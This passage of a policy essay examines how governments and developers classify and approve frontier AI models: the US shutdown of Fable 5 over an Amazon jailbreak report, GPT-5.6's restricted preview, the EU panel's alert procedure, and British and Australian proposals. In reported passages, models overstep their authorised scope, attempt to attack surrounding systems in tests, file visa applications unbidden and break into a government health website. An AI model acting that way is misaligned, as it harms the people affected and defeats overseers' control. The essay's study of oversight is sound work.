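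Lutnick gave no reason in the letter, and Commerce declined to comment on it. Most of the public information about the evidence comes from Anthropic. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic had shown the report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it.

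The comparison does not address every concern officials might have had. By Anthropic's own account, the model behind Fable's safeguards finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Someone who bypasses a weaker model's safeguards gains little, but a limited bypass of Fable's could be followed by a broader one. Anthropic replies that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities, and that probably no developer can prevent every narrow one. If a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, hardly any frontier model could stay on the market.

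A source familiar with the government's thinking gave Axios another explanation, saying that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and that the order would never have come if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. If so, the letter was partly a response to Anthropic's conduct. That is not necessarily improper, since a developer that dismisses warnings is a greater risk. But conduct is a separate criterion from the model's capabilities, and a developer would need to know that officials were judging it on both.

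The restrictions ended in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted selected partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, he cited "significant progress" in the talks and Anthropic's commitment to work on standards for security assessments. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies could then use Mythos again. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models.

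By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, it says, blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company had also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work alongside the government's testers, and computing power for the government's research. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If this accurately describes CAISI's view, it is awkward for the government, because the old safeguards were in place when Lutnick signed the letter.

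Accounts differ on whether the shutdown lasted 18 or 19 days because they use different end dates. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the letter, and Anthropic restored public access on 1 July.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI told the government about GPT-5.6 before releasing it. An unnamed source told Axios that this cooperation had begun before the Fable shutdown (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). The source also said that the White House offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to offer the model at first only to a small set of government-approved partners. OpenAI confirmed the request on 26 June in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026), without naming the offices. According to Axios, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict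 a model before its launch.

Neither side cited a legal obligation. The reason, according to the source, was that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards. Lutnick reportedly spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model.

OpenAI had itself classified Sol, the most capable version, as below the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. In tests on the web browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests cannot capture every way of using a model, and gave this as a reason for stronger safeguards and a phased release. So the company may have wanted some delay anyway, but it said it did not want this kind of government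 process to become the long-term default. It argued that the process kept the best tools from people who defend computer systems, among others.

It is not clear who chose the partners. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" their participation with the government, which could mean only that it sent a list. The Next Web (2026) reported that officials had individually approved each of about 20 partners. If that report is right, officials were deciding which companies could use a commercial product before their competitors.

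A source told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a public launch after CAISI's tests and further meetings. OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Late on 7 July, the company announced that it would release the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and called the government's technical abilities "impressive" (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). This is some evidence that the review improved the model, although Altman had good reason to be polite and did not say what the changes were.

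A White House official denied that the government had cleared GPT-5.6. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that companies alone decide the timing and scope of releases. A week earlier, Lutnick had written on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). The two statements are legally consistent because Fable was under an export control and GPT-5.6 was not. But Lutnick's statement was probably the more useful guide for a developer planning its next release.

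### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its name comes from an executive order of 29 September, which told agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Six companies signed a voluntary safety pledge, the White House Accord, on the same day as the order.

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Hindustan Times' *Trump launches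 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and lists the investor David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its leaders' other posts cover intelligence, consumer protection, military research and personnel, and none of those posts is mainly for testing AI models.

When Trump announced the group, he did not say what authority it would have, as El Cronista noted in *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. Press accounts of its charter describe a body that reviews rather than regulates. The group must report on AI risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of excessive regulation. It must also consider whether the law should require developers to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards.

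The Super Intelligence Force adopted the charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the members also agreed to commission a study of AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". This gives outside experts a place in the process and adds biosecurity, which Executive Order 14409 leaves out of its definition. But the advisers will write a general study at the officials' request and will not classify particular models.

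The group discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting, according to a White House account that Stan cites. But its leaders warned developers that they would not tolerate late incident reports or inadequate corrections. Michael will build a system for developers to report breaches and jailbreaks, and Clayton will lead a working group on the accord. The first incident the group took up involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

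Clayton rejects a pause in AI development and argues that existing consumer protection and product liability laws can deal with the harms. In Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he compares the government's task with aviation, where it promoted both the industry and safety. The comparison only weakly supports his case, because no agency can refuse to certify an AI model the way the FAA can refuse to certify an airliner. Kupor wants more than liability. He told CNBC on 12 October that the government would not "just sit around" and wait for companies to vouch for their own work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials checked compliance. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the task force had no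 durable strategy backed by authority from Congress.

Two later developments have involved more officials and set deadlines, but neither added any power to approve models. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will coordinate AI investigations and prosecutions and act as the department's contact with Clayton's group (National Law Review, *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). On 3 December members of Clayton's group met the companies that had signed the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

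### Is this licensing without published rules?

A person familiar with the Fable case told Axios that the government had created a "de-facto licensing regime". De Mooy develops this charge, writing that for two months officials reviewed models without published criteria or defined timelines, and that developers went along because resisting would probably have been worse for them. Anthropic, for example, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes that the risk of the government switching off its models could have hindered the sale. A developer in that position may find it hard to refuse a voluntary request.

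De Mooy accepts that a security review before release is reasonable in principle. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it uses a transparent process set out in law. Both therefore disagree with the administration mostly about procedure.

The administration's main defence is that there is no licensing. That is legally true of GPT-5.6, but Lutnick's letter about Fable explicitly required a licence. More persuasively, an official told Axios that the government only needed to see models at or above the level of Mythos, so that it could strengthen its own security before they spread. This would affect only a handful of developers. The agencies also had until August to build their framework, and could hardly be expected to ignore a model they thought dangerous in June. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce used the tools it had and can still adopt more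 tailored controls. This is a fair excuse for improvising in June, but it does not explain why the framework should be secret in August.

The executive's clearest advantage was speed. Few regulators could have gone from a first warning to a worldwide shutdown in a day, and the government could reverse the decision if it proved mistaken. But Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model, so even a short shutdown was disruptive. The government could have objected with less disruption before the launch. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified officials several times before then and that they had not objected. According to the company's statement, the US government had also helped test Fable's safeguards. A 30-day review might not have changed the outcome, since people can find a jailbreak at any time after release, but officials could at least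 have decided beforehand how serious a jailbreak had to be before they would act.

Neither case shows whether the executive benefited from its access to secret information, which is supposed to be another of its advantages. The known trigger for the Fable letter was a private company's report, which Anthropic and an outside specialist were able to read and dispute. If the government also had classified evidence, it could have told a few people at Anthropic with security clearance, but nothing public indicates that it did.

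Developers could not have predicted either decision. The closest thing to a published threshold is "Mythos level", a phrase from an unnamed official. It could mean either what a model can do without safeguards or what a user can get out of it. Under the first reading, Fable was covered from the start, and it is puzzling that nobody objected before its launch. Under the second, the evidence from weaker models is highly relevant, because it suggests that the jailbreak had given users nothing new.

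It is harder to judge whether the government treated the two companies equally. The government sent OpenAI a request before launch, but sent Anthropic an order with penalties three days after launch. Just Security notes speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a "supply-chain risk" in February. Bove traces that designation to Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. There are also innocent explanations. Fable was already in public use, and officials say Anthropic had refused to withdraw it voluntarily. By late June the government had also had two more weeks to work out what it wanted from developers. Two cases are too few to choose between these explanations. If the government had published its reasons, outsiders could have checked whether GPT-5.6 had passed a test that Fable failed.

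The Fable order was the more severe of the two decisions, but responsibility for it is clearer. Lutnick signed it, a customer could challenge it in court, and lawyers could examine its legal grounds. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it limited the release at the government's request, while the White House said releases were entirely up to the companies. A customer who lost access for those two weeks would struggle to find a decision to challenge. Under section 5, the executive order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer could not use it to make officials finish a review under the framework that ran past 30 days.

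## Expert bodies with a role in law: the EU panel and the British and Australian proposals

The European Union, unlike the United States, gives experts a role in its law on frontier models. Under the AI Act, a scientific panel can warn the European Commission, the EU's executive, about a particular model, and the Commission decides how to respond. In November 2026 a committee of British MPs proposed that an expert institute supply evidence, ministers set the limits and a new regulator enforce them. The Australian government announced a similar division of work that month. None of these schemes lets the experts make the binding decision, so their influence depends largely on whether anyone has to act on their findings.

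### The EU's scientific panel

Article 68 of the Act (ai-act-law.eu) requires the Commission to set up the panel and choose its members for their up-to-date expertise in AI. Members must be independent of any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, and they may not take instructions from anyone, including the Commission.

The panel mainly serves the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It can alert the Office to models that may pose systemic risks, advise on how to classify models, and help develop tests and benchmarks. It also supports the national authorities that check AI products on the market, if they ask.

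The Act requires a panel, so the Commission could not abolish it by its own decision, but the Commission still has a good deal of control over it. It selects the experts and sets their number after consulting the AI Board, a body of representatives from the member states. It also sets out the procedure for alerts in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454.

The European Commission announced on 1 June, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), that it had appointed 60 experts to the scientific panel. At the same time it appointed an Advisory Forum, through which companies, universities and civil society groups can give their views, but only the panel can issue alerts.

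According to the European Commission, most of the panel's 60 members work in academia, and the rest in civil society, independent research or organisations linked to the public sector. They serve renewable 24-month terms, and their expertise includes offensive hacking, capability testing and measuring training compute. Thirteen are non-EU nationals, including Yoshua Bengio of Canada, who led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The list is some evidence that developers do not employ nearly everyone competent to judge a frontier model. But outsiders see new models later and less fully than developers' staff do, so the panel's usefulness depends heavily on how it gets information.

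### How the panel can raise an alert

The Act has a special category for general-purpose models with systemic risk. These models have capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or have an equivalent impact. The risk must be able to spread widely, for example to public health, safety or fundamental rights across the EU. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition or of learning that it will.

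The presumption would miss some capable models, as every compute threshold does, and the panel is partly a remedy for this. Suppose a company releases a model called Wren in the EU. Wren needed only 6 × 10^24 FLOP because the company trained it on the outputs of a larger model. The company does not consider Wren one of the most advanced models, so it notifies nobody. A member of the panel then tests Wren on the twenty copied networks that testers used for Heron, and it breaks into twelve, one fewer than Heron did.

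The European Commission's page *Article 90* says the panel may send what the Act calls a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk in Article 51. The alert must name a contact at the company, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. It may include information that the panel gathered on its own initiative, such as the result of twelve networks out of twenty. Article 52, on designation, mentions only alerts on the first ground, so a careful panel would probably cite both grounds.

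The panel may send an alert but does not have to, even if every member is worried about Wren. If it doesn't send one, the Commission can still open a case by itself.

"Reason to suspect" is a low standard of evidence, which seems right for this step. A mistaken alert about Wren would waste some of the AI Office's time and make the company answer some questions, but if the panel waits for proof, criminals may be using Wren in the meantime. Rudner argues that the evidence needed depends on how serious a mistake would be, which supports a low standard for an alert and a much higher one for taking a model off the market.

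Wren is an easy case for the panel because anyone can use it. The panel needs the Commission's help to get the training records or the company's own test results. Under Article 91, the panel can make a reasoned request, and the Commission may demand the information from the company if the panel needs it for its tasks and the demand is proportionate. The company must answer the Commission, but the Commission can refuse the panel's request, and the panel cannot issue a binding demand itself. This is a serious limitation for models that a company uses only internally, since no outsider can run those.

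### What the Commission may do with an alert

After receiving an alert about Wren and informing the AI Board, the Commission may use its investigative powers. Article 90 does not require it to use them, sets no deadline for a decision and gives the panel no way to appeal. If the Commission does nothing, Wren stays on the market outside the special category, and its developer has only the duties that apply to general-purpose models more widely, such as keeping technical documentation and having a copyright policy. The panel could send a second alert with better evidence. It would find it harder to pressure the Commission publicly, because its members must keep confidential the information they obtain through their work.

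If the Commission instead takes the alert seriously, it may request information from Wren's developer, who must reply or risk a fine. The Commission then assesses Wren against the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output the model handles, its results on benchmarks and other evaluations, its reach in the EU market, and its number of registered end users. The evaluations can cover how autonomously the model works and which tools it can use. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

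Most of these criteria measure how powerful or widespread a model is, and none sets a probability of harm above which a model counts as too dangerous. The standard also rises as the field progresses, because models are compared with the most advanced ones. If next year's best models break into all twenty networks, it will be harder to argue that Wren's capabilities are equivalent to theirs, even though Wren will be just as useful to an attacker. The Commission could still rely on Wren's impact if enough people use it, but the Act's definition seems poorly suited to a dangerous model with few users.

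If the Commission finds that Wren meets the criteria, it may designate Wren as a model with systemic risk. The developer must then evaluate Wren, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce Wren's systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission must keep a public list of models with systemic risk. If it decides against designation, or never reaches a decision, the alert creates none of these extra duties.

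Wren's developer can ask the Commission to reassess the designation, but only after six months and with detailed new reasons. The Commission must take the request into account but may decline to reassess. The developer could also challenge the designation in the EU courts. A developer above the compute threshold can contest the presumption more easily, by arguing when it notifies the Commission that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

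Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model after consulting the Board. It may do so to check whether the developer has complied with the Act, if the documents are not enough to establish this, or to investigate the systemic risks of a model classified as having them. The Commission may appoint outside experts, including members of the panel, to carry out the evaluation, and may require the developer to provide access to the model and its source code.

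The power to investigate systemic risks covers models with systemic risk, and the Commission has not yet put Wren in that category when the alert arrives. Article 90 allows the Commission to use all the powers in that part of the Act to assess an alert, so it could argue that it may test Wren immediately. Wren's developer could reply that the Commission has to designate the model before testing it. If the developer is right, the Commission would have to classify Wren from documents and from whatever outsiders can learn by using it, which would be workable for a model on public sale.

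The strongest measures are in Article 93. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission may request that the developer reduce it. The Commission may also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model where this is necessary and appropriate. The AI Office can negotiate with the developer first, and if the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission may make the offer binding. Anthropic's promises to the US government before the return of Fable 5 came out of a comparable negotiation, but officials had already stopped the model and no statute described what the promises should cover.

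A developer that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Wren's developer has a turnover of €300 million, 3% is €9 million, so the maximum fine is €15 million. For a developer with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum is €900 million. The same maximum applies to withholding information, refusing access for an evaluation and breaking the Act's other rules on general-purpose models. Here too, the Commission may fine the developer but does not have to.

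### Supervision without approval

Wren's developer never needs permission to release the model under this procedure. Even a developer whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP only has to notify the Commission and follow the rules. The scheme is therefore one of classification and supervision, unlike the approval regime in *Certified Safe*.

The difference matters most when officials are slow or undecided. A model that needs approval stays off the market until the authority decides, which hurts its developer and users, whereas Wren stays on the market while the Commission is undecided and may harm people in the meantime. The Commission can correct this later unless Wren is an open-weight model, in which case the developer will already have made the most important decision by releasing the weights.

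The EU procedure is slower and much easier to follow than the American handling of Fable 5. A developer can read the criteria in advance. The Commission has to give reasons for a restriction and normally has to hear the developer first. It seems very unlikely to go from a telephone call to a worldwide shutdown in a day. That is reassuring if the evidence is as weak as Anthropic claimed, but strong evidence would make the delay alarming.

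There is little experience with the procedure yet, because the Commission appointed the panel only in June 2026 and the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models started to apply in August. In its description of the panel's work, last updated on 5 November, the Commission mentions no qualified alert and no dispute over a designation. This is weak evidence that there were none, because Article 90 does not require anyone to publish an alert. The panel has at least discussed the most serious risks. The Commission reports that the panel held a special meeting on 9 October, about four months after its appointment, on incidents in which developers lost control of models, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and AI that improves itself.

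### The British institute's lack of powers

Britain arguably has the strongest government testing body, but almost no law to support it. The AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023, tests frontier models before release, but it has no legal power to make companies share them and relies on goodwill. Its annual budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through its tests and attracting talented specialists despite paying less than companies do. They also warn that its access to unreleased models has been under threat.

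In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, that other British regulators have no power to test AI systems before release or to prevent a release that poses unacceptable risks. Existing laws apply mainly when somebody deploys a system, so responsibility falls on users rather than designers. The committee called for a single AI regulator and a law that sorts AI systems and models by risk, with heavier duties for the riskier ones.

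If Wren's developer released the model in Britain, AISI could test it as anyone else could and publish a warning, but it could not demand the training records. If the developer disagreed with the warning, it could keep selling Wren without breaking any rule specific to frontier AI. The EU panel can start a legal procedure, though it has fewer facilities than AISI. AISI has the staff to produce far better evidence, but Britain has no official with specific powers over frontier models to whom AISI could send it.

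### The proposal in "Guardrails for growth"

A second parliamentary committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, started work on this problem in October. Its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes a first hearing at which former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. The MPs then put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, before questioning AISI and senior officials.

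The result was the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November as House of Commons paper HC 689. It identifies ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. Three concern the decision to release a model: nobody has a statutory power to obtain access to models, developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before release, and no authority can restrict or halt deployment. The committee values AISI's work highly but stresses that it "is not a regulator". Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or action when the public and company assessments of a model differ.

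That last situation is the main test of a voluntary scheme. Suppose AISI puts the probability of a serious attack with Heron at 2%, while the developer puts it at 0.3%. If the limit is 1%, Heron fails on AISI's estimate but passes on the developer's. In Britain today the developer's estimate prevails, and the developer also chooses the limit. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, an account of the report for lawyers, companies assured the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that they apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

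Under the committee's proposal, ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide which risks society should accept. AISI would give them technical evidence. A new statutory regulator, separate from AISI, would enforce the resulting requirements. It could require independent verification of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill for this in the next parliamentary session.

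This is close to the division that the rule for release suggests. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the committee also wants companies, Parliament and the public to be able to find out who chose a limit, what evidence supports it, how to challenge it, and which body will step in if a company exceeds it. The US government's handling of GPT-5.6 would have failed on most of these points.

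Keeping AISI separate from the regulator has a practical advantage. Engineers may speak more frankly to a research institute than to an authority that can ban their product, and specialists may prefer research to enforcement. But if AISI's findings go straight to the regulator, companies will soon become less frank, and a legal right of access would then matter more than goodwill. Separation can also leave the regulator with conflicting findings. If an independent verifier clears Heron and AISI does not, the regulator needs competent staff of its own to decide which to believe. The committee says that AI safety requires the government to assemble the right skills, and Britain may struggle to find enough people for two such bodies.

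The proposed powers would probably still stop short of a general approval requirement, because developers could deploy a model without permission unless the regulator prohibited it. But the committee also wants mandatory safety assessments, with independent scrutiny, before high-risk systems are deployed, and reassessment after material changes. If developers had to finish the assessment before release and the regulator could delay release while reviewing it, this would differ little from approval in practice. The law would still need a way to decide which systems are high-risk, and whoever made that decision would be classifying them.

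British law could also address only part of the problem. *Guardrails for growth* acknowledges that firms in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most frontier models. A British regulator could stop a company from offering Heron to British customers and pause training in Britain, but it could not pause training in California or prevent a criminal abroad from using Heron against a British hospital. The power to stop a release would be more useful if other countries had it too, but it might still give Britain leverage over companies that want British customers.

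### The British government's position

The government has not gone as far as either committee wants. In April 2026 an MP asked about requiring independent assessments before anyone develops AI systems with dangerous offensive capabilities. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, replied that the government believed "the vast majority" of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He said AISI's role was to build an evidence base for government decisions.

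Regulation at the point of use makes sense for a chatbot that gives medical advice, because a health regulator can supervise the clinic that uses it. It works much less well for hacking, because a gang that uses Wren to break into a hospital has no regulator, and the hospital may not be using AI at all. Narayan's phrase about the vast majority of systems allows for treating frontier models differently, but he did not say how.

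Andy Burnham became prime minister over the summer, and the government's language became more open. Narayan (2026), by then Minister for Artificial Intelligence, wrote to the chair of the business committee on 23 September that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration", wording that neither promised nor ruled out a bill.

Ministers were more negative about particular proposals. During the House of Lords debate on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, Lord Tarassenko proposed amendments to give AISI statutory powers, and Lord Birt proposed a single regulator for cyber resilience. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that the government was rejecting the single regulator, while its own 64 amendments included new powers for ministers over technology contracts with suppliers. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch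 Up* reports that ministers also rejected a "kill switch", a power to turn off an AI model in an emergency, and argues that it could work only with international agreement on when and how to use it. This is largely true of switching off a model on foreign servers for users everywhere, but cutting off access from Britain would not need anyone else's agreement.

Burnham gave the fullest statement of the government's position on 30 November, twelve days after *Guardrails for growth* was published. He told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, that AI was near a tipping point where it could build better AI without human involvement. According to WSOC-TV, AISI believed, but was not certain, that AI capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee them.

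In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the prime minister proposed four international guardrails. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check that developers are managing the risks. AI must serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. At home, he announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

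The third guardrail resembles the committee's independent verification, but Burnham did not propose making it compulsory. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluating their models, which they can decline. Burnham said that elected governments must shape the future of AI, which fits the committee's view that ministers should set the limits. Under the present arrangements, though, a minister who set a limit for Heron would have no dedicated regulator to enforce it. The business committee argues that domestic safeguards must not wait for an international agreement. By convention, the government answers a committee's report within two months, in this case by mid-January 2027.

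### Australia's regulator and safety institute

The Australian government made a firmer commitment after an incident of its own, in which OpenAI agents got into an Australian government health website, including a portal for Medicare statistics. On 10 November 2026 it published the recommendations of a review of the incident and announced that it would legislate mandatory protections for frontier AI. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's account of the plan, says a new "targeted regulator" would enforce the rules with significant penalties. The Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise.

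Frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- allow independent evaluation;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes.

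Britain has no equivalent of the duty to allow independent evaluation, which is the most obvious gap in AISI's position. A company that refused every outside tester could no longer operate lawfully in Australia. But none of the six duties requires a company to wait for anyone's approval, and the list does not include a power to stop a release, which the British committee considered essential. The regulator might fine a company for managing a risk badly and still be unable to keep the model off the market. The legislation may add a power to block releases, because the government has so far announced only the broad policy, without a draft bill or a starting date.

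The plan also leaves open which models it would cover. The government describes frontier AI as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability". Piper Alderman notes that the legal test could use training compute, capability, revenue or something else. This choice will largely determine how much influence the experts have. With a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the regulator could classify most models from developers' records, and the institute would have little to do until after classification. Wren would fall outside the scheme unless the law allowed exceptions. With a capability threshold, somebody would have to judge whether twelve networks out of twenty puts Wren at the cutting edge, and the regulator would probably ask the institute. The institute would then be close to classifying models itself, even if the regulator signed the decision.

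Reporting is the most developed part of the plan. The government accepted all 18 recommendations from the review of the health website incident. One is to consider requiring companies to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving AI agents within set times. Another is to explore limits on how the authorities may use a company's reports against it. A parliamentary committee had recommended similar limits in October, though the government did not mention them when it announced the six duties. Such limits may encourage companies that fear prosecution to report more, but may also give companies less reason to prevent incidents.

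Such reports could supply some of the information that outside experts lack. OpenAI's engineers saw suspicious traffic two months before they understood it, and a regulator with similar reports from several companies might have recognised the pattern sooner. In the EU, Wren's developer would have to report serious incidents under the systemic-risk rules only after the Commission had designated the model. An Australian law that required reports from every frontier company would avoid this delay if its definition of a frontier company covered Wren's developer.

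## Decision by developers and industry-funded bodies

Where no law requires approval, the developer of a frontier model classifies it and decides whether to release it. Several American proposals from 2026 would move much of this work to other private organisations. One would give it to an industry-funded standards body, and another to government-licensed private evaluators.

### How a company classifies its own model

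OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for severe harms such as cyberattacks. OpenAI commits not to release a model that reaches High until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision. OpenAI also announced an outside advisory group of experienced cyber defenders, the Frontier Risk Council, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Warns New Models Pose ‘High’ Cybersecurity Risk* (2025). The council might notice something that employees miss, but it cannot stop a release. The same company writes the categories, runs the tests, chooses how much risk is acceptable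 and decides what to sell.

### OpenAI's decisions on Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company reached this conclusion the night before, based on tests and expert assessments. A model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

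The company confirmed the classification on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also built a complete attack on a well-defended browser. The attack ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. Sol had built only some components of such an attack.

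OpenAI released the model on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after its first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the company's first model at the Critical level. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and held back a larger training run until 28 August.

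OpenAI could test Astra before any outsider had it, and it published an unwelcome result within a day. The delays probably cost it money. An external body without access to unfinished models could not have acted so early.

But OpenAI also decided that its safeguards were good enough, and that judgement is much harder to check. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the rules on hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while Sol refused 59%. This is a large improvement, though about one attempt in twelve still succeeded. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915^10). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has further safeguards, such as classifiers and account monitoring, so the true risk may be much lower. OpenAI did not say what refusal rate would have been too low for release.

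OpenAI also tested whether a model would attack the systems around it when its task was too hard. Without production safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that Astra's planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, and that OpenAI had shelved the public release planned for October.

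The decision on GPT-6.1 is good evidence that a company will sometimes stop a release without being ordered to. But OpenAI could have released the model despite the same results, and outsiders might not have known about them. OpenAI also still had Astra to sell, and a company with no other competitive model would be under more pressure to explain away a bad result.

### Anthropic's change to its pledge

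Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge. The news outlets Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

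A reasonable argument for this change is that if only the most careful company pauses, a less careful one may take the lead, and the world may be no safer. But a company with such a rule would not have to stop in a close race, when it would be most tempted to cut corners. OpenAI's framework similarly lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

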